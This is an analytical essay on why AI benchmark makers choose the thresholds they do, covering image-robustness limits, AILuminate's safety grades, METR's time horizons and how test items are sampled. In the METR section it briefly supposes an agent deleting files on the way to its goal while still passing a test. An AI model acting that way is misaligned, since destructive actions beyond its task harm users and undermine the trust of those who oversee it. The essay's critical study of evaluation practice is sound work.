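Among academics, existing practice came far ahead of deployment. Outside academia the two were level, since the three-point gap amounts to about one person. This is probably because people think about deployment when they have something to deploy, and 42% of respondents ranked the inability to deploy among their three main constraints. But performance in deployment covers more than harm. Only 20% of respondents systematically measured fairness and inclusion problems beyond toxic language, and 34% agreed that such problems matter less for academic prototypes.

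The 55% is also an uncertain measure of convention. Zhou and colleagues point out that people may rely on existing practices because new ones are hard to develop, because an audience expects the old ones, or because they want to compare their results with earlier work. Many respondents reported practical limits, with 59% putting a lack of relevant datasets among their top three constraints and 50% putting a lack of expert annotators there. The respondents were mostly researchers working on English, recruited through contacts and social media, and they answered before chatbots became widely used.

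Longer interviews show how one choice can have several reasons. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 creators of well-known datasets. Some had built benchmarks, including the language-understanding tests GLUE and SuperGLUE, and others had built training data. All mentioned pressure on time, money or computing. A creator of the IKEA Assembly dataset had wanted a better balance of men and women, but the team kept the data it had already collected, which was mostly of men, because it had no time or budget to replace it.

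Other creators described something closer to convention. A creator of GLUE regarded benchmarks with many citations as "implicitly community vetted". Others said that reviewers expect researchers to test a new model on the same benchmarks as the last one, even when those are outdated or flawed. The team behind C4, a large collection of web text for training models, removed pages using a public list of obscene words, which they left unchanged to avoid imposing their own beliefs about what is bad. The filter removed a disproportionate amount of health information for LGBTQI+ people. As Douglas would have predicted, the team still made a value judgment when they adopted somebody else's list, but they did so without examining it.

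Benchmark makers also have reasons other than habit and thrift. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) counts the motives that makers stated in their papers, coded once internally and once by outside annotators. The most common was greater difficulty, found in 16 or 17 papers depending on the coder, followed by a new task in 10 and more realistic questions in 9 or 10. Makers who want a harder test are responding to earlier results, because the old test no longer separates the best models. This gives them a reason to abandon an established benchmark, though they may still keep its format and metric.

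Even when benchmark makers follow established standards, they may have to put effort and careful thought into applying them. Engdahl (2024), in *Agreements ‘in the wild’*, studied a group from industry and universities as it built a benchmark dataset of daily activities for computer vision. The group used standards for describing activities, labelling data and benchmarking, but its members had to reach agreements among themselves to make those standards work in practice.

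### What a missing reason can prove

Critics often attribute the pattern in the reviews to the culture of the field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, which draws on about 110 critical studies, concludes that cultural, commercial and competitive pressures shape benchmarks and often put record scores ahead of society's concerns. It also notes that many, if not most, papers introducing benchmarks don't discuss the underlying assumptions. The studies were found by following citations from one critical paper to others, so they give a good picture of the objections but not of how common the faults are.

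The undiscussed assumptions are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that a safety benchmark reports only a pass rate and its makers say nothing about harm. How much their silence favours one explanation over another depends on how often each kind of maker would be silent:

odds after = odds before × (chance of silence under explanation 1 / chance of silence under explanation 2)

If, to use invented numbers, 90% of makers who copied the pass rate from earlier work don't mention harm, and 90% of those who chose it because it is easy to measure don't either, then the omission can't help us tell convention from ease of measurement. If only 45% of makers who had weighed the harm left it out, the omission would double the odds of both convention and ease of measurement relative to deployment risk.

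Even that ratio may be too high, because makers have a motive to leave out their rationale. One creator told Orr and Crawford that reviewers copy a paper's stated limitations into their reasons for rejecting it. Makers who explain which harms a benchmark was designed around also reveal which ones it leaves out. If that risk keeps 75% of the makers who considered harms from explaining their choices, the ratio falls to 1.2, and a reader can infer very little from a missing rationale.

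Most of the reviews' findings fit several explanations equally well. Exact matching takes almost no effort, gives the same result whoever runs it, and is standard practice, and any of these could explain its use. A single message is easier to test than a conversation, which needs a person or a second model to play the user. Yu and colleagues describe the usual predefined prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement". Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6% reused material from existing benchmarks, which saves work and may also help their makers compare new results with old ones.

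The missing error bars are stronger evidence of convention. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with any uncertainty estimate or statistical test. Yet the simplest margin of error requires only the score and the number of questions, as in the calculation for GPQA-Diamond, and reporting it leaves the scores just as comparable. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, at least in safety research, where Yu and colleagues found that the makers of 94% of benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. Some makers may prefer not to reveal that the gaps between models could be due to chance, but they can leave the margin out only because reviewers and readers don't insist on it.

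Changes over time can also help separate the explanations, because habit alone should keep designs stable. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests for language models between January 2022 and August 2026. The table compares the first eight months of 2024 with the same months of 2026. A benchmark can appear in more than one row.

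| Feature | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring against a reference answer or by a fixed metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Scoring by a language model | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Scoring by running code or checking the result in an environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Scoring by people | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Interactive tests | 9.5% | 28.2% |
| Fixed set of tasks or starting points | 95.7% | 95.0% |

Scoring changed quickly, although habit supposedly holds it in place. Scoring by language models rose by 14.5 points, mostly because benchmark makers began scoring the same broad kinds of system in a new way. Tests of agents, which act through software tools, grew from 9.0% to 28.3% of the papers, but Wang calculated that this growth accounts for only 0.6 points of the rise. The other 13.9 points come from changes within the two groups, agent benchmarks and all others.

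The fall in scoring by people suggests that benchmark makers adopted model judges partly to cut costs, since a model can grade thousands of answers for much less than a person would charge. Model judges can also grade long answers that exact matching can't handle, so some makers may have adopted them to get a more valid score. Others may have copied what other makers were doing, since a fashion can spread fast. The figures are stronger evidence against makers keeping old habits than against their picking up new ones. Nearly all benchmarks still used a fixed set of tasks, and most of the interactive ones were built on top of such a set. Habit could explain this, but makers also have good reason to want a fixed set, because it gives every model the same starting point. Wang checked by hand that 99 of 100 sampled papers belonged in the collection but did not measure the accuracy of the design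 labels, so small differences between years mean little. The large differences would remain even if up to 5% of the labels were wrong.

Companies' choices of which benchmarks to advertise show less sign of convention. Baack and colleagues (2026) counted 231 benchmarks that developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. If developers chose benchmarks mainly to keep their results comparable with competitors', or because everybody reports the same tests, their choices would overlap far more. Most comparisons could still rely on a small core of shared benchmarks, and developers who pick different benchmarks may build and score them in the same way.

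Some better evidence on why benchmark makers reuse old items would be easy to get. Bean and colleagues have published their coding, so someone could check how many makers who reused items also compared their results with the old scores. Those who did had a use for comparability, while the rest were more likely saving effort or following habit. The reviewers agreed poorly on whether a paper made such comparisons (kappa = 0.220), so someone would need to reread the papers.

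An experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could give experienced benchmark makers the same set of questions and ask them to choose a metric, a sample size and a pass mark. They would tell one group that a hospital will act on the result, give another a budget ten times as large, and tell a third that no earlier scores exist. The change that affected choices most would suggest the main reason behind them. Companies that build both public benchmarks and private ones for their own launches could run a version of this without recruiting anyone, by comparing the choices the same team made for each.

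## Thresholds in use and where they came from

Without such an experiment, the best evidence of why benchmark makers chose a number is usually the number's history. Three widely used thresholds can be traced through public records: the limit on how far an attacker may alter an image in a robustness test, the highest rate of harmful answers that still earns a chatbot the grade "Good", and the success rate at which a task counts as one an AI agent can do.

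### How far an attacker may alter an image

In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier give a wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake. A test of how well a classifier resists adversarial examples must limit the changes, because otherwise an attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog.

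The usual limit, written ε, applies to every pixel. Digital images store the strength of each colour in a pixel as a number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each of these numbers by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The benchmark reports robust accuracy:

robust accuracy at ε = share of images for which the smallest change that fools the model is larger than ε

The image counts against the model if 7 steps are enough to fool it, and in the model's favour if the attacker would need 9.

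In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues limited the change in each pixel value to 8 steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed 0.3 of the range, or about 77 steps. They wanted the altered image to look similar to the original, and called for better measures of similarity. That explains why the limit is small, but they give no reason in the main text for choosing 8 over 6 or 10.

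Researchers commonly tested new attacks on the models that Mądry and colleagues had released, which probably helped the number to spread. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. They said they used thresholds "established in the literature", which earlier researchers had chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Keeping the label the same is partly a matter of convenience, because a computer can then check the model's answer against the original label without anyone looking at the altered picture.

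At 8/255, altered images only roughly keep their original labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people the altered CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). They estimated that human accuracy, too, would level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their labels. The study was small, so the 90% is approximate. Still, researchers who cared only about preserving labels would have reason to choose a lower limit.

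### Would a real attacker obey the limit?

If the limit reflected deployment risk, real attackers would have a reason to stay within it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to set up the problem, looked for such attackers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They found well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by no more than ε. But they could not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice.

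In the pay-per-view example, a pirate streams a boxing match to people who have not paid, and software looks for copies of the original broadcast. The pirate has to alter the video enough to fool the software, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed. They will put up with cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can enjoy the fight. Pirates already make such changes, which far exceed the 8/255 limit. Similarly, somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

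The limit also matches human vision poorly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes many pixel values by a large amount, so the rules forbid it. Gilmer and colleagues tried some forbidden changes on the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its limit. The classifier got every image wrong when they altered only the background around each digit. Drawing random lines across the digits typically took about six attempts to fool it. A person could still read the digit in both cases.

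To set a limit according to risk, a developer would need to know what changes attackers of a particular system can make, how often they attack and how much harm a wrong label does. The last two also determine whether a defence is worth having, because defences often lower accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training. Their robust version managed 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under the strongest attack. Suppose that the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, and that attackers supply a share q of all images. The two networks are equally accurate when

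95.2 × (1 − q) = 87.3 × (1 − q) + 45.8 × q

which gives q ≈ 15%. If a mistake on an attacked image is ten times as bad as any other mistake, the break-even share falls to about 1.7%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind for another defence, which was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

They accepted that small changes are worth studying for reasons unrelated to security, such as understanding how neural networks generalise or how they differ from biological vision. Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant the limit to define a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions came from training directly on the toy problem and did not seem to carry over. Croce and colleagues acknowledged such criticism but pointed to uses of robust models in transfer learning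 and in making models easier to interpret. A risk-based limit would make little sense for those uses, since no attacker is involved.

### Robustness tests in 2025 and 2026

*SORA* (2026), a paper on training robust classifiers quickly, still uses 8/255 for most of its datasets, "similar to all previous works". For greyscale medical images, it lowers the limit to 3/255 so that the changes stay imperceptible and the labels stay correct, but it does not mention the consequences of a wrong medical label.

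*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on software that reads ballots, comes closer to basing its limit on how the software is used. The researchers judged changes below 8/255 unnoticeable on a screen and changes of 16/255 unnoticeable in the physical world. Ballots may be the kind of case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find, since voters and officials can look at the paper and a visible mark might give the attack away. The right limit then depends on what those people would notice, and the study's figure of 16/255 for the physical world is twice the usual limit.

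Fixed limits have helped researchers compare their work. Attackers had broken more than 50 published defences by adapting their methods to each one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that leaderboards with predefined attack settings then made evaluations reliable and reproducible. The problem is far from solved, as *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) points out, so the scores can still separate better models from worse ones.

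Models can be compared without fixing a single limit, however. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticise current benchmarks for using "a single, arbitrary ε" and instead measure robust accuracy over the whole range of possible limits. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models. In the per-pixel test on ImageNet, every model moved at least two places in the ranking as the limit varied. On CIFAR-10, one model came third at 8/255, with 66.7% against the leader's 67.9%, but first by a clear margin over the whole range. The gap at 8/255 is 12 images in a sample of 1,000, so the usual ranking gave little evidence of which of these two models was more robust.

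Their overall score weights every part of the range equally, which is also a choice, much like averaging over all cost ratios. They advise anyone choosing between two defences to consider which sizes of change matter most in their application, and the full curve makes this possible.

Ease of measurement explains why the limit is small and applies to each pixel, since a computer can then reuse the old labels, but it is no longer much of a reason to test at only one limit. The method from Scionis and colleagues that needs the fewest passes through the model traces a whole curve across limits with 4,000 per image, while the standard set of attacks can take more than 6,000 at a single limit. Comparability is a better reason, because developers trained many of the models to withstand changes of 8/255. But RobustBench offers more than 80 models for download, so researchers could rerun them at other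 limits, and guidelines have long recommended reporting the full curve. The choice of exactly 8/255, and the habit of reporting results only at that limit, are therefore mostly convention.

### Grades relative to small open models

The industry consortium MLCommons grades chatbots on safety with a benchmark called AILuminate. Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren (2025), in *AILuminate*, introduced version 1.0 with a large group of co-authors from universities, public bodies and companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Google DeepMind. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, among them violent crime, hate and unqualified medical or financial advice. The official test uses 12,000 unpublished prompts in each language, and a group of specially tuned models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. As of June 2026, MLCommons was using this scale:

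| Grade | Rate of rule-breaking answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons calculates the reference rate by combining the results of two models. They are the two safest it tested among those with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters.

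The published grades don't show what these ratios mean in absolute terms, but the boundaries on individual result pages do. MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)*, the version 1.0 result for an older OpenAI model, lists separate boundaries for each hazard. For violent crimes they lie at 10.9%, 32.6% and 65.1%, or 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times a reference rate of about 21.7%. The same arithmetic gives the reference rates for other hazards:

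| Hazard | Reference rate | Highest rate that still earns "Good" |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.9% | 22.4% |
| Violent crimes | 21.7% | 32.6% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 24.4% | 36.6% |

A chatbot could thus give rule-breaking answers to more than a third of the prompts about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons and still be rated "Good" on that hazard. Of the 12 hazards, weapons have the most lenient boundaries and hate has the strictest. This order reflects how the small reference models performed, not how severe the hazards are, and those models happened to do worst on the weapons prompts.

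These rates come from prompts that people wrote to draw out harmful answers, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would see one. The weapons prompts may be harder to handle safely than the hate prompts, and dividing by a reference rate adjusts for that. A relative grade also helps if the judging models make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the harmful answers from every system, all the rates are too low but the ratios don't change.

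MLCommons grades this way because it intends "Good" to mean a competitive level of safety given the state of the art, and it warns that the grade does not mean a system is free of risk. It does not explain in its notes to the results why the boundaries lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate. A comparison with the market is useful to a buyer who has to choose one of the chatbots on sale, but much less useful to a buyer who could decide not to use a chatbot at all, because every available system might be too dangerous for the purpose.

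A chatbot's grade can also change even if the chatbot is no more harmful than before. One that breaks the rules on 20% of the violent-crime prompts is "Good" against a reference rate of 21.7%. If the next generation of small models halved the reference rate, the same chatbot would drop to "Fair". This puts useful pressure on developers to keep up, but a hospital that had judged a 20% rate acceptable would have no new reason to worry.

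A risk-based scale would start with the amount of harm, B, that each hazard may contribute. If requests of kind k make up a share pₖ of real use and a failure has severity sₖ, the highest acceptable failure rate is

fₖ = B / (pₖ × sₖ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that weapons requests are 1,000 times rarer than requests for hateful text, but a failure is 100,000 times as bad. The limit for weapons should then be 100 times stricter than the limit for hate. The actual limit for "Good" is about 2.2 times more lenient for weapons than for hate. To set better limits, MLCommons would need data on what people ask real chatbots, estimates of severity and some agreement on B. Companies rarely publish such data, and the answers would differ between a homework helper and a general assistant.

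MLCommons sets the boundary for "Excellent" at fewer than 0.1% rule-breaking answers, regardless of how other systems perform. It calls this its "current ideal goal" and applies it to every hazard. The test has barely enough prompts to measure a rate this low. Of the 12,000 prompts in the whole set, a system can fail at most 11. If the prompts were spread evenly, each hazard would have 1,000, and a system would need zero failures to get below 0.1%. Even with zero failures, a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% would be consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level.

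Of the four reasons, comparability explains the grades from "Poor" to "Very Good", which could not exist without other systems' results. The multipliers are the same for every hazard, so the stakes do not affect them, and cheaper testing would give MLCommons no reason to change them. MLCommons was not following the field's habits either, because most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed report a plain pass or fail rate. Deployment risk had more influence on which hazards the benchmark covers, and perhaps on the 0.1% goal.

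### The 50% time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Length is how long the task takes a human expert, and the agent usually works several times faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

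METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t. The fit produces two numbers for each agent: h, the length at which p is 50%, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

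p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the expression in brackets equals 1, which leaves h. In an analysis from March 2026, METR put h at 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic had released the month before. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, and therefore a β of about 0.59. The formula then gives:

| Required success rate | Time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
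|---|---|
| 50% | about 12 hours |
| 80% | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | about 18 minutes |
| 98% | about 1 minute |
| 99% | about 19 seconds |

The same agent's time horizon can be a long working day or less than half a minute, depending on the threshold. The last two rows are unreliable because they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Language models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change only turned failures into successes. With those values, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes or more instead of 19 seconds.

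### Why METR doesn't report 99%

METR's reasons are practical. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. The results would also be more sensitive to broken tasks. In a note that METR published in January 2026, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors estimated that each band of task lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks. METR's whole suite had about 230 tasks in March. The author added that if 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model might stall at 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

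The logistic curve itself shows how much the threshold affects the cost. If β is known and all the tasks are close to the horizon in length, the number of tasks that METR needs for a given precision is proportional to

1 / (p × (1 − p))

For the same precision, the number of tasks needed to estimate a horizon is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This equals 4 at 50%, 6.25 at 80% and about 101 at 99%, so a 99% horizon needs about 25 times as many tasks as a 50% horizon, while an 80% horizon needs only about 1.6 times as many. The extra tasks are a strong reason to avoid 99% but a weak reason to prefer 50% to 80%. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons, though the 50% figure gets most of the attention. The 80% figure is also less stable. When METR tried other reasonable curves on recent models, the 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up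 to 100%.

The choice of threshold matters much less for tracking progress. If β is the same for all models, every 80% horizon is the same fraction of the corresponding 50% horizon, and both double equally fast. METR found that a version of its model with one shared β predicted unseen results best, which supports this assumption. The January note treats the long-run growth rate as more important than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while plausible systematic errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

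Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among 228 tasks, those that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than those that take 2 minutes, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean constant progress.

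### When half the time is good enough

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the 50% threshold arbitrary and objects that a graph based on it doesn't address reliability. METR's author agrees that the measure has limits, and writes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes on them are serious and hard to detect.

The cost ratio determines the required success rate, just as it determines the best threshold for a message filter, so 50% can be too lenient or too strict. If an undetected failure loses as much as a success gains, the required rate is 50%. If it loses 49 times as much, the required rate is 98%. If the user can spot a failure at once and loses only the price of the attempt, say a tenth of what a success is worth, an agent is worth using when it succeeds more than 10% of the time.

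For assessing misuse, the share of tasks that an agent can ever solve is more informative than its 50% horizon, because a criminal who can repeat an attack needs only one success. Ten independent attempts with a 50% chance each would almost always include a success, but METR's results show that attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would help only with the mixed group.

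The threshold could also be human reliability, since people fail long tasks too. An outside analysis of METR's data estimated the longest task length at which an agent still succeeds more often than METR's human participants did. For GPT-5 this was about 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours. The horizon based on human reliability doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every 7 months over the same period.

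This threshold has a clear meaning for an employer choosing between a person and an agent, but the human data are too weak to support it. METR's participants often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty and may have had too little incentive to persist. For Claude Opus 4.5, the method gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, because the model's success rate fell with task length almost as fast as the participants' did. When the analyst assumed that people would succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% in METR's fit, the horizon dropped to 36 minutes. A fixed 50% threshold is less meaningful to the employer, but it gives more stable horizons.

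The choice of tasks limits what a user can learn about risk from any success rate. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks punish mistakes, so an agent that deletes a few files on the way to its goal could pass the test and still be unsafe to use. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

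The longer tasks are needed because even an agent's 50% horizon is uncertain when it solves nearly everything in the suite. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That uncertainty is much larger than any effect of moving the success threshold from 50% to, say, 45% or 55%.

Of the four reasons, ease of measurement best explains why METR avoids very high success rates, and a METR author recommends more flexible curves to anyone with enough tasks to measure them properly. Comparability explains little, because METR can calculate a horizon at any other rate for all the models it has already tested from the same two fitted numbers, and it re-estimated many of the old results when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026. The headline figure does not change with the stakes, which is reasonable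 for a measure of progress but leaves users to choose their own threshold. METR publishes its data and code, so a company that needs an agent to succeed 80% or 90% of the time can calculate the horizon for that rate itself. If it needs 99%, it will have to collect hundreds of short tasks from its own work and test the agent on those.

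## How test items are chosen and what they leave out

A company that builds a test from its own work has to decide how many tasks of each kind to include. If it collects 90 bug fixes and 10 requests for new features, bug fixes will count nine times as much in the overall score, even if nobody thinks they are nine times as important. Every dataset includes only some of the cases its makers could have used, and the mix implies a judgment about how much each kind of case matters.

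The overall score is a weighted average:

S = Σ (wₖ × aₖ)

Here wₖ is the share of items of kind k, and aₖ is the model's accuracy on them. With invented accuracies for two models, the mix of tasks decides which one looks better:

| | Bug fixes solved | New features solved | Score with 90% bug fixes | Score with 50% bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 76% | 60% |
| Model B | 74% | 60% | about 73% | 67% |

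The models tie when bug fixes make up about 77% of the tasks. A firm that mostly maintains old software should prefer A, and a firm building a new product should prefer B. If the makers publish accuracy for each kind of task, both firms can apply their own weights. They can't weight a kind of task that the dataset omits, because there is no accuracy figure for it.

### Four ways to draw a sample

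Convenience sampling means taking whatever items are easy to get, such as old exam questions or public code. Roughly two fifths of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used it for at least some of their items, though that count is uncertain. It's hard to say what population the average score on such a dataset describes.

In random sampling, every case in a defined population has the same chance of selection, so the average score estimates performance on the whole population. Benchmark makers need a list of that population to sample from, and the sample will probably miss rare cases. If one request in 10,000 concerns poisons, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none.

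Stratified sampling deals with rare cases by dividing the population into kinds and drawing a set number at random from each. A plain random sample of 500 programming tasks would include only about 20 of a kind that makes up 4% of the population, so the score on that kind would have a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. A stratified sample could include 100 of them. The makers would then weight each kind by its real share of the population when they calculate the average.

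Targeted sampling picks cases for a particular property, such as being difficult, dangerous or known to make current models fail. This finds failures efficiently, but, as with the AILuminate prompts, the resulting failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

### Borrowed datasets

Careful sampling is expensive, and researchers can avoid the expense by using a dataset that somebody else has made. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied this habit in papers from 2015 to 2020. Their source was Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked machine-learning papers to datasets and tasks. For each task, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure better known from studies of income inequality:

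G = (average difference in use between two datasets) / (2 × average use)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If five datasets have 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 uses, the average difference between two of them is 24. Dividing that by twice the average number of uses, which is 20, gives G = 24/40 = 0.60. The median task in 2020 also had a coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 in five years, though concentration grew more slowly in language processing.

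Many popular datasets were first developed for other tasks. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation used datasets developed for that task. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that account for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the catalogue.

Koch and colleagues saw good reasons for some of this concentration. Researchers need to work on a shared benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and only a few institutions can obtain data such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. But Koch and colleagues also warned that datasets borrowed from one task may fit another badly, and that the field may overestimate its progress if everyone works on the same few datasets.

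Language-model developers now use a much wider range of tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counted 190 benchmarks in 61 documents from major developers, and Baack and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks developers highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one developer's releases. Developers also drop old tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test, now that the strongest models do so well on both. Indian models have their best results on these two tests, which buyers can no longer use to compare them with the leading models.

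Models are also hard to compare when papers rarely reuse the same benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) surveyed models that analyse satellite images and similar data. The three most popular benchmarks accounted for only 10.6% of evaluations. The rest were spread over 398 others, most of which appeared in one or two papers, so nobody could credibly rank the models from published results.

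A large number of datasets does not guarantee variety. *InclusionMed* (2026) surveyed 388 medical benchmarks, nearly all released in 2025 or 2026. Institutions in the United States and China had released 69% of them, and 88% included English. A hospital that treats patients in Swahili could find little among them that resembles its own work.

### Agent benchmarks and the labour market

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks with the work Americans do. They sampled about 10,000 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and used GPT-5 to match each one to the jobs and activities in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They then compared the results with employment and pay. In a check of 90 tasks, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

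Most of the benchmark tasks fell under computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields were nearly absent, even though people in them do most of their work on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

In a single test that pooled all these examples, failing every management task instead of solving them all would lower a model's score by only 1.4 points. The benchmarks also concentrated on finding information and working with computers, and rarely tested dealing with other people.

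Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, saying that benchmark makers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and a computer can check the result. They infer this from the benchmarks' contents and did not ask the makers. Familiarity could also explain it, since benchmark makers usually know programming better than law. But the difficulty of grading is a plausible reason for the lack of management tasks, which often have vague goals and results that take months to appear.

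Employment is only one way to judge whether a test's tasks are representative. If people mostly give agents programming work, a test full of programming tasks could match real use better than it matches the labour market. To find out, researchers would need records of what people ask agents to do. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that better programming can speed up work in other fields. Neither employment nor use is enough to estimate deployment risk, because one mistake in a court filing may do more harm than many broken web pages.

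### SWE-bench, from bug reports to retirement

SWE-bench, one of the most popular programming benchmarks, began with material that programmers had produced for their own purposes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took it from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users there report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and contributors propose changes called pull requests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the programming language Python. They kept a request only if

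- the project had accepted it,
- it resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and
- at least one test failed before the change and passed after it.

This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original collection. A model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes the tests.

Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and tested. The test requirements made automatic grading possible. The best model they tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. They called the benchmark "a faithful mirror of real world coding environments", but acknowledged that it covered only Python and that code that passes tests can still be less thorough, efficient or readable than code written by a person.

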